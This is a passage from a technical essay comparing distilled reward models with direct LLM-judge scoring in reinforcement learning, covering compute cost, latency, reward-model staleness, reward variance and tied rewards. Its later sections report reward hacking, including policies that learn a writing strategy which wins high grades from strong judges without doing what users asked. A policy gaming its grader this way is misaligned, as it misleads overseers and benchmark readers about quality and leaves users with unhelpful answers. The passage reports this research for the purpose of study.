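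A larger batch would strengthen the case for labeling in advance. Liu's policy runs used a batch of 1,024 and lasted up to 1,200 steps, so the longest required at least 1.2 million scores, more than seven times the number of labels in the judge's training set. If gpt-oss-120b had done the scoring during training, the developer would have paid the labeler's price for every score.

### Waiting for scores

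A slow labeler also leaves other hardware idle. If 32 GPUs wait one minute for 1,024 scores, the delay wastes 1,920 GPU-seconds, or almost 2 per response. $c_L$ should include that time even though the labeler never used those GPUs.

Xu and colleagues timed a small preference model and DeepSeek-R1 on the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench. The small model took 107 seconds on four A100 GPUs, and DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113 seconds, about ten times as long. But the service hosting DeepSeek-R1 could process only 200 requests per minute, and at that rate 2,985 requests take 896 seconds. Most of the difference therefore reflects this limit, and a service with more capacity could have been much faster. On the 11,943 pairs of RM-Bench, the small model took 518 seconds and DeepSeek-R1 took 5,642 seconds, of which the limit accounts for 3,583.

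A rate limit is a much bigger problem for direct feedback than for distillation. At 200 requests per minute, labeling 100,000 pairs in both orders for distillation takes almost 17 hours, but no training run is paused in the meantime. With direct feedback, scoring the 1,024 responses in each training step takes five minutes at the same rate, so a run of 380 steps would spend 32 hours on scoring alone.

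This helps explain why Xu's team sent only some pairs to DeepSeek-R1. In training, the policy wrote four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, which gives roughly 117,000 pairs. Judging them all would have taken at least 9.7 hours at the service's limit, while the 21,363 pairs in their largest routed run would have taken 1.8 hours. Counting queries slightly understates the time this method takes, because the pairs it selects are harder and DeepSeek-R1 reasons about them for longer. On RM-Bench, judging 44.1% of the pairs took 3,007 seconds when the router picked the most uncertain ones and 2,615 seconds when it picked at random.

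If many judgements run in parallel, a large difference in computation may have little effect on the length of a run. Xie and colleagues trained the same policy twice, once with their 1.7-billion-parameter classifier and once with Qwen3-8B, which wrote out a verdict for each criterion. Added up over all parallel calls, judging took 2.33 hours with the classifier and 24.98 hours with Qwen3-8B, 10.7 times as long. The full runs took 8 hours 52 minutes and 11 hours 12 minutes, so the run with Qwen3-8B was only 1.26 times as long. The rest of the time went to writing responses, updating the policy and saving its weights, which took the same time with either model.

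Both ratios are correct, but the first matters more to a developer who pays for the judge's computation, and the second to one who is waiting for the result. The policy trained with the classifier, the cheaper scorer, also got a higher rubric score from GPT-4o (0.643 against 0.594). However, the classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels, which gives that policy an advantage when GPT-4o is the grader.

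### Keeping the scorer's GPUs busy

Reserving GPUs for the scorer keeps it from competing with the policy for memory, but those GPUs are often idle. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on software tasks with 32 H800 GPUs, four of which they reserved for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Those four had an average utilisation of 7.4%, so each score cost over 13 times as much as it would have on fully used GPUs. The per-response costs in the break-even formula hold only if the developer can use idle GPUs for other work.

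Gao's team moved the reward model to a serverless platform, a cloud service that starts copies of a program when requests arrive and stops them afterwards. Utilisation of the scoring GPUs rose from 6% to 88%, and the time spent generating responses in each step fell by half. This works because the reward model's weights don't change during training, so any copy gives the same score. A prompted labeler with fixed weights can run the same way, and several training runs can share it.

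A reward model that keeps learning from new labels is harder to serve this way, since every copy needs the new weights after each update. Gao found that sending the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model from one cluster to another took 9 seconds over a fast network and 30 seconds over a slower one. The delay hardly matters for a small reward model, but it could add up over hundreds of steps for a large judge that learns alongside the policy.

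Developers can also score responses while other work continues. Gao's system starts scoring each response as soon as it is complete instead of after the whole batch. Meanwhile, the policy can train on responses from a copy of itself that is at most one version older, a limit the developers found to be a good balance between speed and stability. *RRC* similarly runs several copies of a generative reward model in parallel and requests scores while the policy is being updated.

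When an agent operates a computer, the policy's GPUs are idle while the computer carries out a click or opens a page. *SeekJudge* (2026) uses these pauses to start judging the agent's work during the task. It sends the agent's screenshots and actions to a judging server as they occur, and the server completes the early stages of the evaluation before the task ends, so only the last stage delays training.

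Overlapping scoring with other stages can also slow training down. *StageBreaker* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for video models, compares separate scoring GPUs with having all stages take turns on the same GPUs, with the total number of GPUs held constant. Training was 22% slower with separate scoring GPUs, which were busy for only 36% of each step while the others were overloaded. Policy training still had to wait for the scorer to finish the whole batch, which reduced the expected benefit of overlap.

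All of this hides the judge's running time or spreads it over more hardware, but the judge still has to write the same number of tokens. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tries to reduce that number by having the judge do its intermediate reasoning in a short series of internal vectors instead of words. Each vector can hold more information than a token. With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the judge's accuracy over eight kinds of task was competitive with that of judges trained on similar data to write out their reasoning. If such judges also work well as a source of reward, direct scoring with reasoning could take much less compute, but developers would lose the written explanations that let them check why a response got its score.

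## Does distilling lose quality?

A distilled reward model usually ranks responses less accurately than its labeler. For example, Zhou and colleagues' plainly distilled student scored 12 points below GPT-4o on RewardBench. But developers want a good policy, and a less accurate scorer doesn't always produce a worse policy. The most direct test is to train the same policy twice, once with the labeler as the scorer and once with a reward model distilled from it, and have people compare the results.

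### The head-to-head experiment

Lee and colleagues ran this test on summaries of Reddit posts, using versions of PaLM 2 XS for the policy, the labeler and the reward model. One run took its rewards from a reward model trained on the labeler's pairwise preferences, and the other took them from the labeler's own grades from 1 to 10. The rest of the training was the same.

Three human evaluators then ranked each set of summaries without ties. The starting policy in the table is PaLM 2 XS after ordinary fine-tuning on summaries, before any reinforcement learning.

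| Comparison | Share of wins | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct against the starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled against the starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Direct against distilled | 60% | 56% |

The differences between the two routes are statistically significant before correction. Lee and colleagues corrected for length because reinforcement learning made the summaries longer, and people often prefer longer ones. They fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. They call this method imperfect and give no significance tests for the corrected figures.

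An advantage of 56 to 44 is modest and may partly be luck. The significance tests account for chance variation in the ratings but not in training, and the paper reports only one policy for each route. The researchers also picked each final policy from four saved versions, using another language model's verdicts and their own reading of about a dozen examples. Repeating both runs a few times would show whether the advantage is reliable.

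### Why the direct run may have won

Lee and colleagues suggest that direct feedback did better because it avoids two problems: a reward model imitates the labeler imperfectly, and it becomes stale if it stays fixed during training. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, since the distilled run was exposed to both problems and the direct run to neither.

The accuracy figures give little support to the idea that imitation errors were responsible. The reward model agreed with held-out human choices 66.4% of the time, while the labeler that taught it agreed with human annotators only 62.7% of the time. The two test sets differed, but the labeler's set contained only pairs on which the annotators were confident, which should have made it easier. By this measure, the student was if anything better than its teacher. That can happen when a labeler's errors are partly random, because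 they tend to cancel out over thousands of training pairs. (No one measured how well the labeler's grades matched human opinion, so the grades may have been better than its pairwise choices.)

The labeler's task also differed between the two runs. PaLM 2 XS has a severe position bias, which affected its pairwise choices but not its grades. Averaging over both orders turned many of those choices into near ties, so much of the reward model's training data may have carried little information. Position bias could therefore explain some of the difference, though the researchers didn't test this. If it does, the advantage of direct feedback should shrink with a larger labeler, which usually has less position bias.

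With a better judge, comparing responses may even be more accurate than scoring them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language models on descriptions of a simulated landing craft, measuring accuracy against the task's own reward. Both models were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them, and the difference was larger for the stronger model. That model's scores clustered at a few values, with 731 descriptions receiving a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs had tied scores. Only 2.7% tied when the model ranked the descriptions. The direct run in Lee's experiment avoided most such ties by averaging all ten grades, weighted by their probabilities. Still, the study suggests that pairwise judging was a disadvantage in Lee's experiment mainly because the labeler was weak.

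The prompts also differed. The labeler got detailed instructions and explained its reasoning before giving each pairwise label, but it got a short prompt and wrote no explanation when grading.

Two more experiments would have helped separate these explanations. Training a reward model on the labeler's grades would have shown how much the judging format matters. Training a new reward model on the labeler's judgements of the policy's latest summaries would have shown the effect of staleness. A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found neither experiment and no replication of the original one.

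Later results are less favourable to the plain grade that won here. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a plain grade came last among the direct methods, and Shen and colleagues cite that work when they describe grading without a reference answer as a poor reward signal. Gunjal's comparison shows that developers can improve on plain grades, but it didn't include a reward model distilled from the same judge, so it doesn't show that distillation would have done better.

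### A large labeler distilled or a small one used directly

Lee's experiment compared the two routes using the same labeler, but few developers face that choice. Direct feedback needs so many judgements that the realistic choice is often between distilling a large labeler and using a small one directly.

Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of policy but never compared them with each other. On summaries, the policy trained with a reward model distilled from PaLM 2 L beat the starting policy 71% of the time, and the policy trained on direct scores from the smaller PaLM 2 XS beat it 74% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 66%.

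That difference is too small to rely on. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a policy trained with the same recipe and the same large labeler beat the starting policy 67% of the time instead of 71%, so evaluations of one recipe can differ by more than the two routes do.

After correcting for length, the summarization policy distilled from PaLM 2 L beats the starting policy 59% of the time, as often as the one distilled from PaLM 2 XS. The direct policy wins 65% of the time. Taken at face value, this puzzling result means that using the much better labeler made no difference after distillation. Even without the correction, the difference between the two distilled policies (71% against 68%) was not statistically significant.

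The experiment by Xie and colleagues with rubric judges is closer to the comparison developers need, and it had the opposite result. The distilled classifier produced a better policy than Qwen3-8B did as a direct judge. But GPT-4o was both the classifier's teacher and the final grader, so neither experiment settles whether distilling loses quality. A good test would compare the two policies directly, with people or an unrelated model as the judge.

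### How a reward model goes stale

Ackermann and colleagues explain that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because it only approximates the labeler's preferences and the approximation was fitted to earlier responses.

Suppose a labeler prefers longer answers up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the starting policy writes answers of 40 to 80 words. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word learns to reward every extra word, and it ranks all the training pairs correctly. If the policy then starts writing answers of 150 to 250 words, the reward model ranks every pair of these wrongly. Training on more pairs from the starting policy wouldn't help, because the labeler prefers the longer answer in all of them.

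Write $\theta_{\text{start}}$ for the parameters that fit the starting policy's responses best and $\theta_{\text{now}}$ for those that fit the current policy's responses best. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}$ is the reward model's average loss on the current policy's responses, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta_{\text{start}}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta_{\text{now}}).$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. After that, standard training keeps using the parameters on the left, while the policy needs those on the right.

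A reward model that could represent the labeler's preferences exactly would not have this problem if it were trained on an unlimited sample from the starting policy. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the sample would eventually include enough 200-word answers to learn from. Real datasets are far too small for this.

In Lee's experiment, the mismatch existed from the start, because the reward model learned from summaries that OpenAI had collected from its own models in 2020. PaLM 2 had written none of them. The policy then trained for up to about 7,300 steps, which gave it ample time to move further from those summaries.

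Accuracy can fall substantially on unfamiliar data. The preference model that Xu and colleagues trained was right on 79.3% of pairs held out from its own dataset. On RM-Bench, which contains different kinds of prompts and responses, it was right on 68.0% of all pairs and 44.9% of the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9% of the hard pairs.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that unfamiliarity is the cause, because benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The same preference model scored 87.3% on RewardBench, which was just as new to it. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence by sorting the pairs within each benchmark by their distance from the training data. On both benchmarks, accuracy fell as this distance grew.

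The routing results suggest that the preference model has particular trouble with unfamiliar pairs, beyond any difficulty they pose for all judges. Sending the most unfamiliar 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy by 13.9 points, and sending the rest as well added only another 6.2. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore better than the preference model by roughly 30 points on the unfamiliar pairs and by roughly 10 on the others. The preference model had learned from human labels, but the problem does not depend on whether the labels come from people or a model.

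There is less evidence from policies in training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one continually adapted to the current policy's responses. The policy trained with the adapted reward model improved faster on the true reward and did better on a separate test set, as would be expected if the fixed reward model had become stale.

A prompted judge should hold up better, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested whether one does. It trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on questions with known answers, but the reward was a language model judge's estimate, without access to the answer key, of the probability that an answer was correct. Over the 25,600 answers in a run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy at every stage, so the error didn't grow as the policy changed.

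This result supports direct feedback, but the test was easy because the run was short, the policy was small, and each answer was either right or wrong. A policy trained on preferences about style or helpfulness has many more ways to drift into responses that a judge scores wrongly.

### Accuracy and the final policy

Lee and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict the quality of a policy from the accuracy of its scorer. They trained two reward models on separate sets of summary labels from PaLM 2 L. One set was made with a basic prompt and the other with a detailed prompt that also asked for an explanation.

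| | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's agreement with human annotators | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's agreement with held-out human choices | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Policy's win rate against the starting policy | 63% | 67% |

The reward model that agreed more with people produced the worse policy. In a head-to-head comparison, human evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. The labeler's agreement with people did predict which policy was better. With only two policies, this could be a coincidence, and the researchers say more experiments are needed.

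Their comparisons between human and AI labels show the same kind of mismatch.

| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Evaluators preferred each policy equally often |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy 52% of the time, not a significant difference |
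| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of responses harmless with human labels, 88% with AI labels |

The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on every task, but none of them produced a better policy. Part of their lead probably came from the test pairs, which were from the same datasets as their training labels. A reward model can score higher on such pairs by learning the habits of one group of annotators, but that doesn't improve the policy's results when other people evaluate it.

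These results weaken the argument that a student's lower accuracy must harm the policy. But the differences in accuracy were mostly small, so the results don't make accuracy irrelevant. They don't extend to a student as inaccurate as Zhou's plainly distilled one, which picked the wrong answer in six out of seven hard pairs. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers can only assess a reward model properly by training a policy with it and having people evaluate the result.

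### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy measures only whether the better response gets the higher score. But the policy also learns from how much higher the score is, because a larger advantage produces a larger update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences.

They measure the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. This reward variance is

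$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses that the policy writes independently. The variance is low if the responses that the policy is likely to write all get similar scores.

If the policy writes four responses equally often, labelled A to D from best to worst, two reward models could score them like this.

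| Response | Scores of reward model 1 | Scores of reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| D (worst) | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.1025 |

Reward model 1 is perfectly accurate, but training with it barely changes the policy at each step. Reward model 2 confuses A with B and C with D, yet training with it quickly moves the policy away from the two bad responses.

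Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\bigl(\text{average reward variance}\bigr)^{-1/3},$$

if everything else is equal. The variances in the example differ by a factor of 820, so this minimum is about nine times as long with reward model 1. A second theorem shows how far apart accuracy and speed can be. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly compared with another that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each possible response.

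A reward model that trains a policy slowly can still produce the better policy in the end. With enough training, reward model 1 would lead the policy to A, while reward model 2 would lead it to B and keep it there. But a run with a limited budget may stop long before this difference matters.

The scale of the scores complicates comparisons of variance, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without adding any information. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise the scores in their experiments. GRPO similarly divides by each group's standard deviation, but this also magnifies noise when scores are nearly equal. According to the paper, experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and standard algorithms, including GRPO, support the theory. In some cases, a substitute reward model with higher variance produced a better policy than the true reward did.

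This last finding implies that a student that copies its labeler imperfectly could still train a policy better than the labeler would, if its scores separate the policy's responses more clearly. But a student can also do worse if it's trained on soft labels, because it learns to give two responses nearly equal scores when the label is close to even. Averaging PaLM 2 XS's verdicts from both orders must often have produced such labels. Lee's training algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so low variance may have slowed the distilled run in the head-to-head experiment, in addition to the other possible causes. This too is an inference, since the paper doesn't report how much the scores varied.

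Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate a weak policy's responses but give almost the same score to everything a stronger policy writes. A benchmark result can't show how much the scores will vary on a new policy's responses, so a developer who uses a published reward model, or one from an earlier run, should check this on the new policy.

### Tied rewards

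Direct feedback has its own version of this problem. A judge that answers yes or no to a handful of criteria can produce only a few different totals, so all the responses in a GRPO group may tie, and the policy then gets no training signal from that group. Ties between different responses are rare with a reward model because its scores can take almost any value.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using eight responses per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or gpt-oss-20b, and the larger gpt-oss-120b graded the finished policies.

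In their standard setup, the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then answers true or false. Across the eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, 26% to 38% of the pairs within a group had identical rewards, and 3% to 8% of groups were completely tied. Replacing true or false with a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations.

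The ratings also seemed to produce better policies, with higher average scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence by itself, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses almost a quarter of the time. The result is more convincing with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, where ratings did better in 7 of 8 comparisons, compared with only 3 of 8 with the smaller judge.

For both judges, accuracy was a misleading guide to whether the policies improved. Zhang and colleagues measured it against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Using ratings instead of true-or-false judgements made gpt-oss-20b less accurate in all four of its combinations, even though its policies mostly improved. Ratings made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more accurate in three of four combinations, but most of its policies didn't improve. Accuracy in the two formats isn't strictly comparable, because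 a rating that is off by one point still counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true or false counts as zero.

Other results from the same experiments don't fit the conclusion that ties matter more than accuracy. The table shows two cases in which changing the judge's instructions greatly increased the number of ties for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Judge and subject | Instructions | Tied pairs | Completely tied groups | Policy's score |
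|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 on HealthBench |
| gpt-oss-20b, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 on HealthBench |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, science | One criterion per query | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558 on ResearchQA |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, science | All criteria in one query | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547 on ResearchQA |

In the first case, more than a third of the groups gave the policy no training signal, and its score was the same as before. In the second, a third of the groups gave no signal, and the score fell by about one point. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run and may not represent the whole of training, but these results show no clear effect of ties on the policy.

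Another result goes against the simple explanation. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its verdict before its critique rather than after, the share of tied pairs rose in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet the policies scored higher in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then reach the wrong verdict because of it. If so, the reduction in misleading rewards helped the policies more than the extra ties hurt them.

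A tie is also the right result when two responses are equally good, because it leaves the policy unchanged. A reward model might instead score them 0.501 and 0.499. In a group of two, GRPO would turn these scores into advantages of +1 and −1 and train the policy on a difference in quality that doesn't exist. Scores that always differ are useful only if the differences reflect quality, whether the scores come from a distilled reward model or a judge that gives finer grades.

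## Which reward is easier to exploit?

A policy drifts towards whatever its scorer overrates, and in the distilled route the scorer's mistakes have two sources. Write $q$ for the true quality of a response, $L$ for the labeler's score and $S$ for the student's score, all on the same scale. Then

$$S - q \;=\; \underbrace{(S - L)}_{\text{copying error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(L - q)}_{\text{labeler's error}}.$$

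A policy trained on the student reward model can exploit both the labeler's errors and the student's errors in copying the labeler, while a policy trained directly on the labeler's scores can exploit only the labeler's errors. In theory, direct feedback is therefore safer when the labeler is the same. How much safer depends on how large each kind of error is and how easily a policy finds it, but most experiments have measured only the copying errors.

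### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge the true quality of a very large number of responses would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained policies against the small models and used the large one to grade the results. An evaluator in this double role is a gold judge, because its score counts as the truth. The experiment was meant to study human feedback, but it is also a case of distilling one model's preferences into a smaller one.

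As a policy trained, the student's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the student. (The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$.

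With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. When $d$ reaches 7.4, the policy is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5.

In the experiments, a larger student had about the same $\alpha$ and a smaller $\beta$, so the policy had more room to improve before the decline began. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, students of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

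Two other results were less expected. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the student sooner. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked like early stopping: it halted the policy at some point along the curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

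Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked more closely at the amount of data. Their gold judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

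Here $K$ is the limit on how far the policy may diverge from its starting point, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between responses, and $p$ measures how well comparisons on one prompt generalise to another. A policy that must stay close to its starting point can't gain much, however good its reward model is. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further adds no guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation.

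The bound grows very slowly with data. When data is the limit, doubling the possible gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to its fourth power, for example from about a thousand to about a trillion. In the experiments, the best gold reward grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest student. Aouad and colleagues applied optimisation pressure by picking the best of up to 8,192 responses and by reweighting responses, and they left policy training for later work.

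Overoptimization also happens without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula also fits methods such as DPO when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

All these experiments treat the gold judge as right by definition, so they can measure only the copying error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once policies could.

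### Students that score and students that reason

Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges repeated this design with much stronger models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, which graded responses from 0 to 9. Its students were small Qwen3 models. The score-only students had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning students, which wrote out their reasoning before the grade, had 1.7 to 8 billion. Most of the reasoning students' improvement came from imitating the gold judge, and the reinforcement learning that followed mainly reduced malformed answers.

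Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, were trained with GRPO on the students' grades. At intervals, both the student and the gold judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Before any policy was trained, Liu and colleagues measured how well each student agreed with the gold judge, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}.$$

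For grades, the disagreement $D$ is the average squared difference between two scores. If that average is 1 between the student and the gold judge, and 8 between grades paired at random, alpha is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, usually written as 87.5 on a scale to 100. Perfect agreement gives 100 and chance gives 0. Qwen3-14B scored 41.7 when it graded without reasoning or special training, and 87.8 as a score-only student.

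Every policy trained on a score-only student ended in severe reward hacking, even though the student seemed to be a good copy. The student's grades rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's grades fell. With larger students, the gold judge's grades peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao's curves would predict. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, using the 14-billion-parameter student and the Llama policy, and hacking occurred at all four.

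Reasoning students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave the opposite result. The gold judge's grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and did not fall at the end. The smallest reasoning student, with 1.7 billion parameters, still led to a decline, but a milder one than its score-only counterpart.

Several control experiments tested what made the difference.

| Student | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the policies |
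|---|---|---|
| Score-only, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Score-only, 14B, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
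| Reasoning, 4B, high effort | 85.9 | Grades kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, high effort | 89.3 | Grades kept rising |

The students in the third and fourth rows reasoned before grading, but learned to do so only from rewards for matching the grade. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough, and the student had to learn to reason at length in the way the gold judge does.

A student's agreement with its teacher poorly predicted whether it would lead to reward hacking. The student with the highest agreement in the table did, while a reasoning student with lower agreement and less than a third of the size did not. A likely reason is that the researchers measured agreement on earlier responses from other models. On a policy's new responses, a student that has learned the steps of a judgement may stay closer to its teacher than one that has learned only to predict the result.

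Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without training it on the gold judge's output. Its grades for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's grades showed only limited improvement. This setup, with direct feedback from a small prompted judge, is the closest the study comes to the direct route.

### Winning over the judge

The policy that the gold judge rated best, a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning student, had learned a systematic way of writing that gets high grades from a judge without doing what the user asked. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses by hand and found this strategy consistently. Going by the gold judge's grades alone, distilling its reasoning had been a success.

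The judge's prompt already contained a rule against responses designed to win a high score, because such responses had appeared in early trials. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it after several attempts.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed competitor. The 8-billion-parameter policy won 89.6% of comparisons on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on difficult technical questions. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning student that compared responses in pairs, learned a related strategy and won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did worse, so the outcome depends partly on the starting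 model.

These results change how the table should be read. The high-effort reasoning students did not prevent the kind of reward hacking that matters to a user. Their copying error was apparently small enough that the policy instead exploited a weakness they shared with their teacher. If so, the gold judge's rising grades are evidence that the students copied their teacher faithfully, including its weaknesses.

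This failure is harder for a developer to notice than the one with score-only students. If a policy exploits a copying error, its grades from the labeler get worse, so a periodic check with the labeler exposes it. That check doesn't catch a policy that exploits the labeler's own error, because the labeler's grades for it keep improving.

### Policies trained on the labeler itself

None of the runs by Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to score a policy during training. The strategy fools gpt-oss-120b, so a policy trained on its grades could presumably find it too, but the study can't show whether it would or how long it would take.

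*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* fills part of this gap, because it uses gpt-oss-120b directly as the training grader and compares it with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Both graders check medical and scientific answers against rubrics. The stronger reference is a panel of other models, though the paper stresses that the panel isn't ground truth either. On the starting answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority 92% of the time, while GPT-4o mini agreed 76% to 82% of the time.

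The paper defines the exploitation rate as the share, by weight, of the criteria credited to the policy since training began for which the panel judges the credit wrong. If a policy gains credit for three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the panel rejects the credit for the second, the rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%. Policies exploited errors less with the stronger grader, but the panel still rejected a notable fraction of the new credits throughout training.

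Other reports also describe policies exploiting judges that were not trained for the task. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) concludes that prompted judges of mathematics are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning, and warns against using them carelessly as rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* found no growing error in a judge of short answers, but that run lasted only 100 steps, and Liu's policies needed at least 700 before their grades rose sharply.

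The evidence so far supports a limited version of the argument for direct feedback. A score-only student is easier to exploit than the strong labeler it learned from, since Liu's policies could raise the student's grades almost to the maximum while the labeler's grades fell. But no experiment here trains the same policy against both and has people grade the results. The comparison is also with a student of the same labeler, whereas developers who score directly often choose a weaker judge to save money. They accept more error from the judge itself in return for removing the error introduced by copying it.

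### Biases that stay hidden

Even without any trick, a labeler may rate a certain tone or format higher than people do. Both routes pass this bias on to the policy, and if the developer evaluates the policy with the same labeler or a closely related model, the result looks like an improvement in quality.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a relationship of this kind inflates results. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of a smaller model, the "student", on each set. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For each pair of judges, the paper compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student,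 and Gemini gives it 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two judges.

With Mistral-7B as the smaller model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends on the pair. The effect also shrinks as the relationship becomes more distant.

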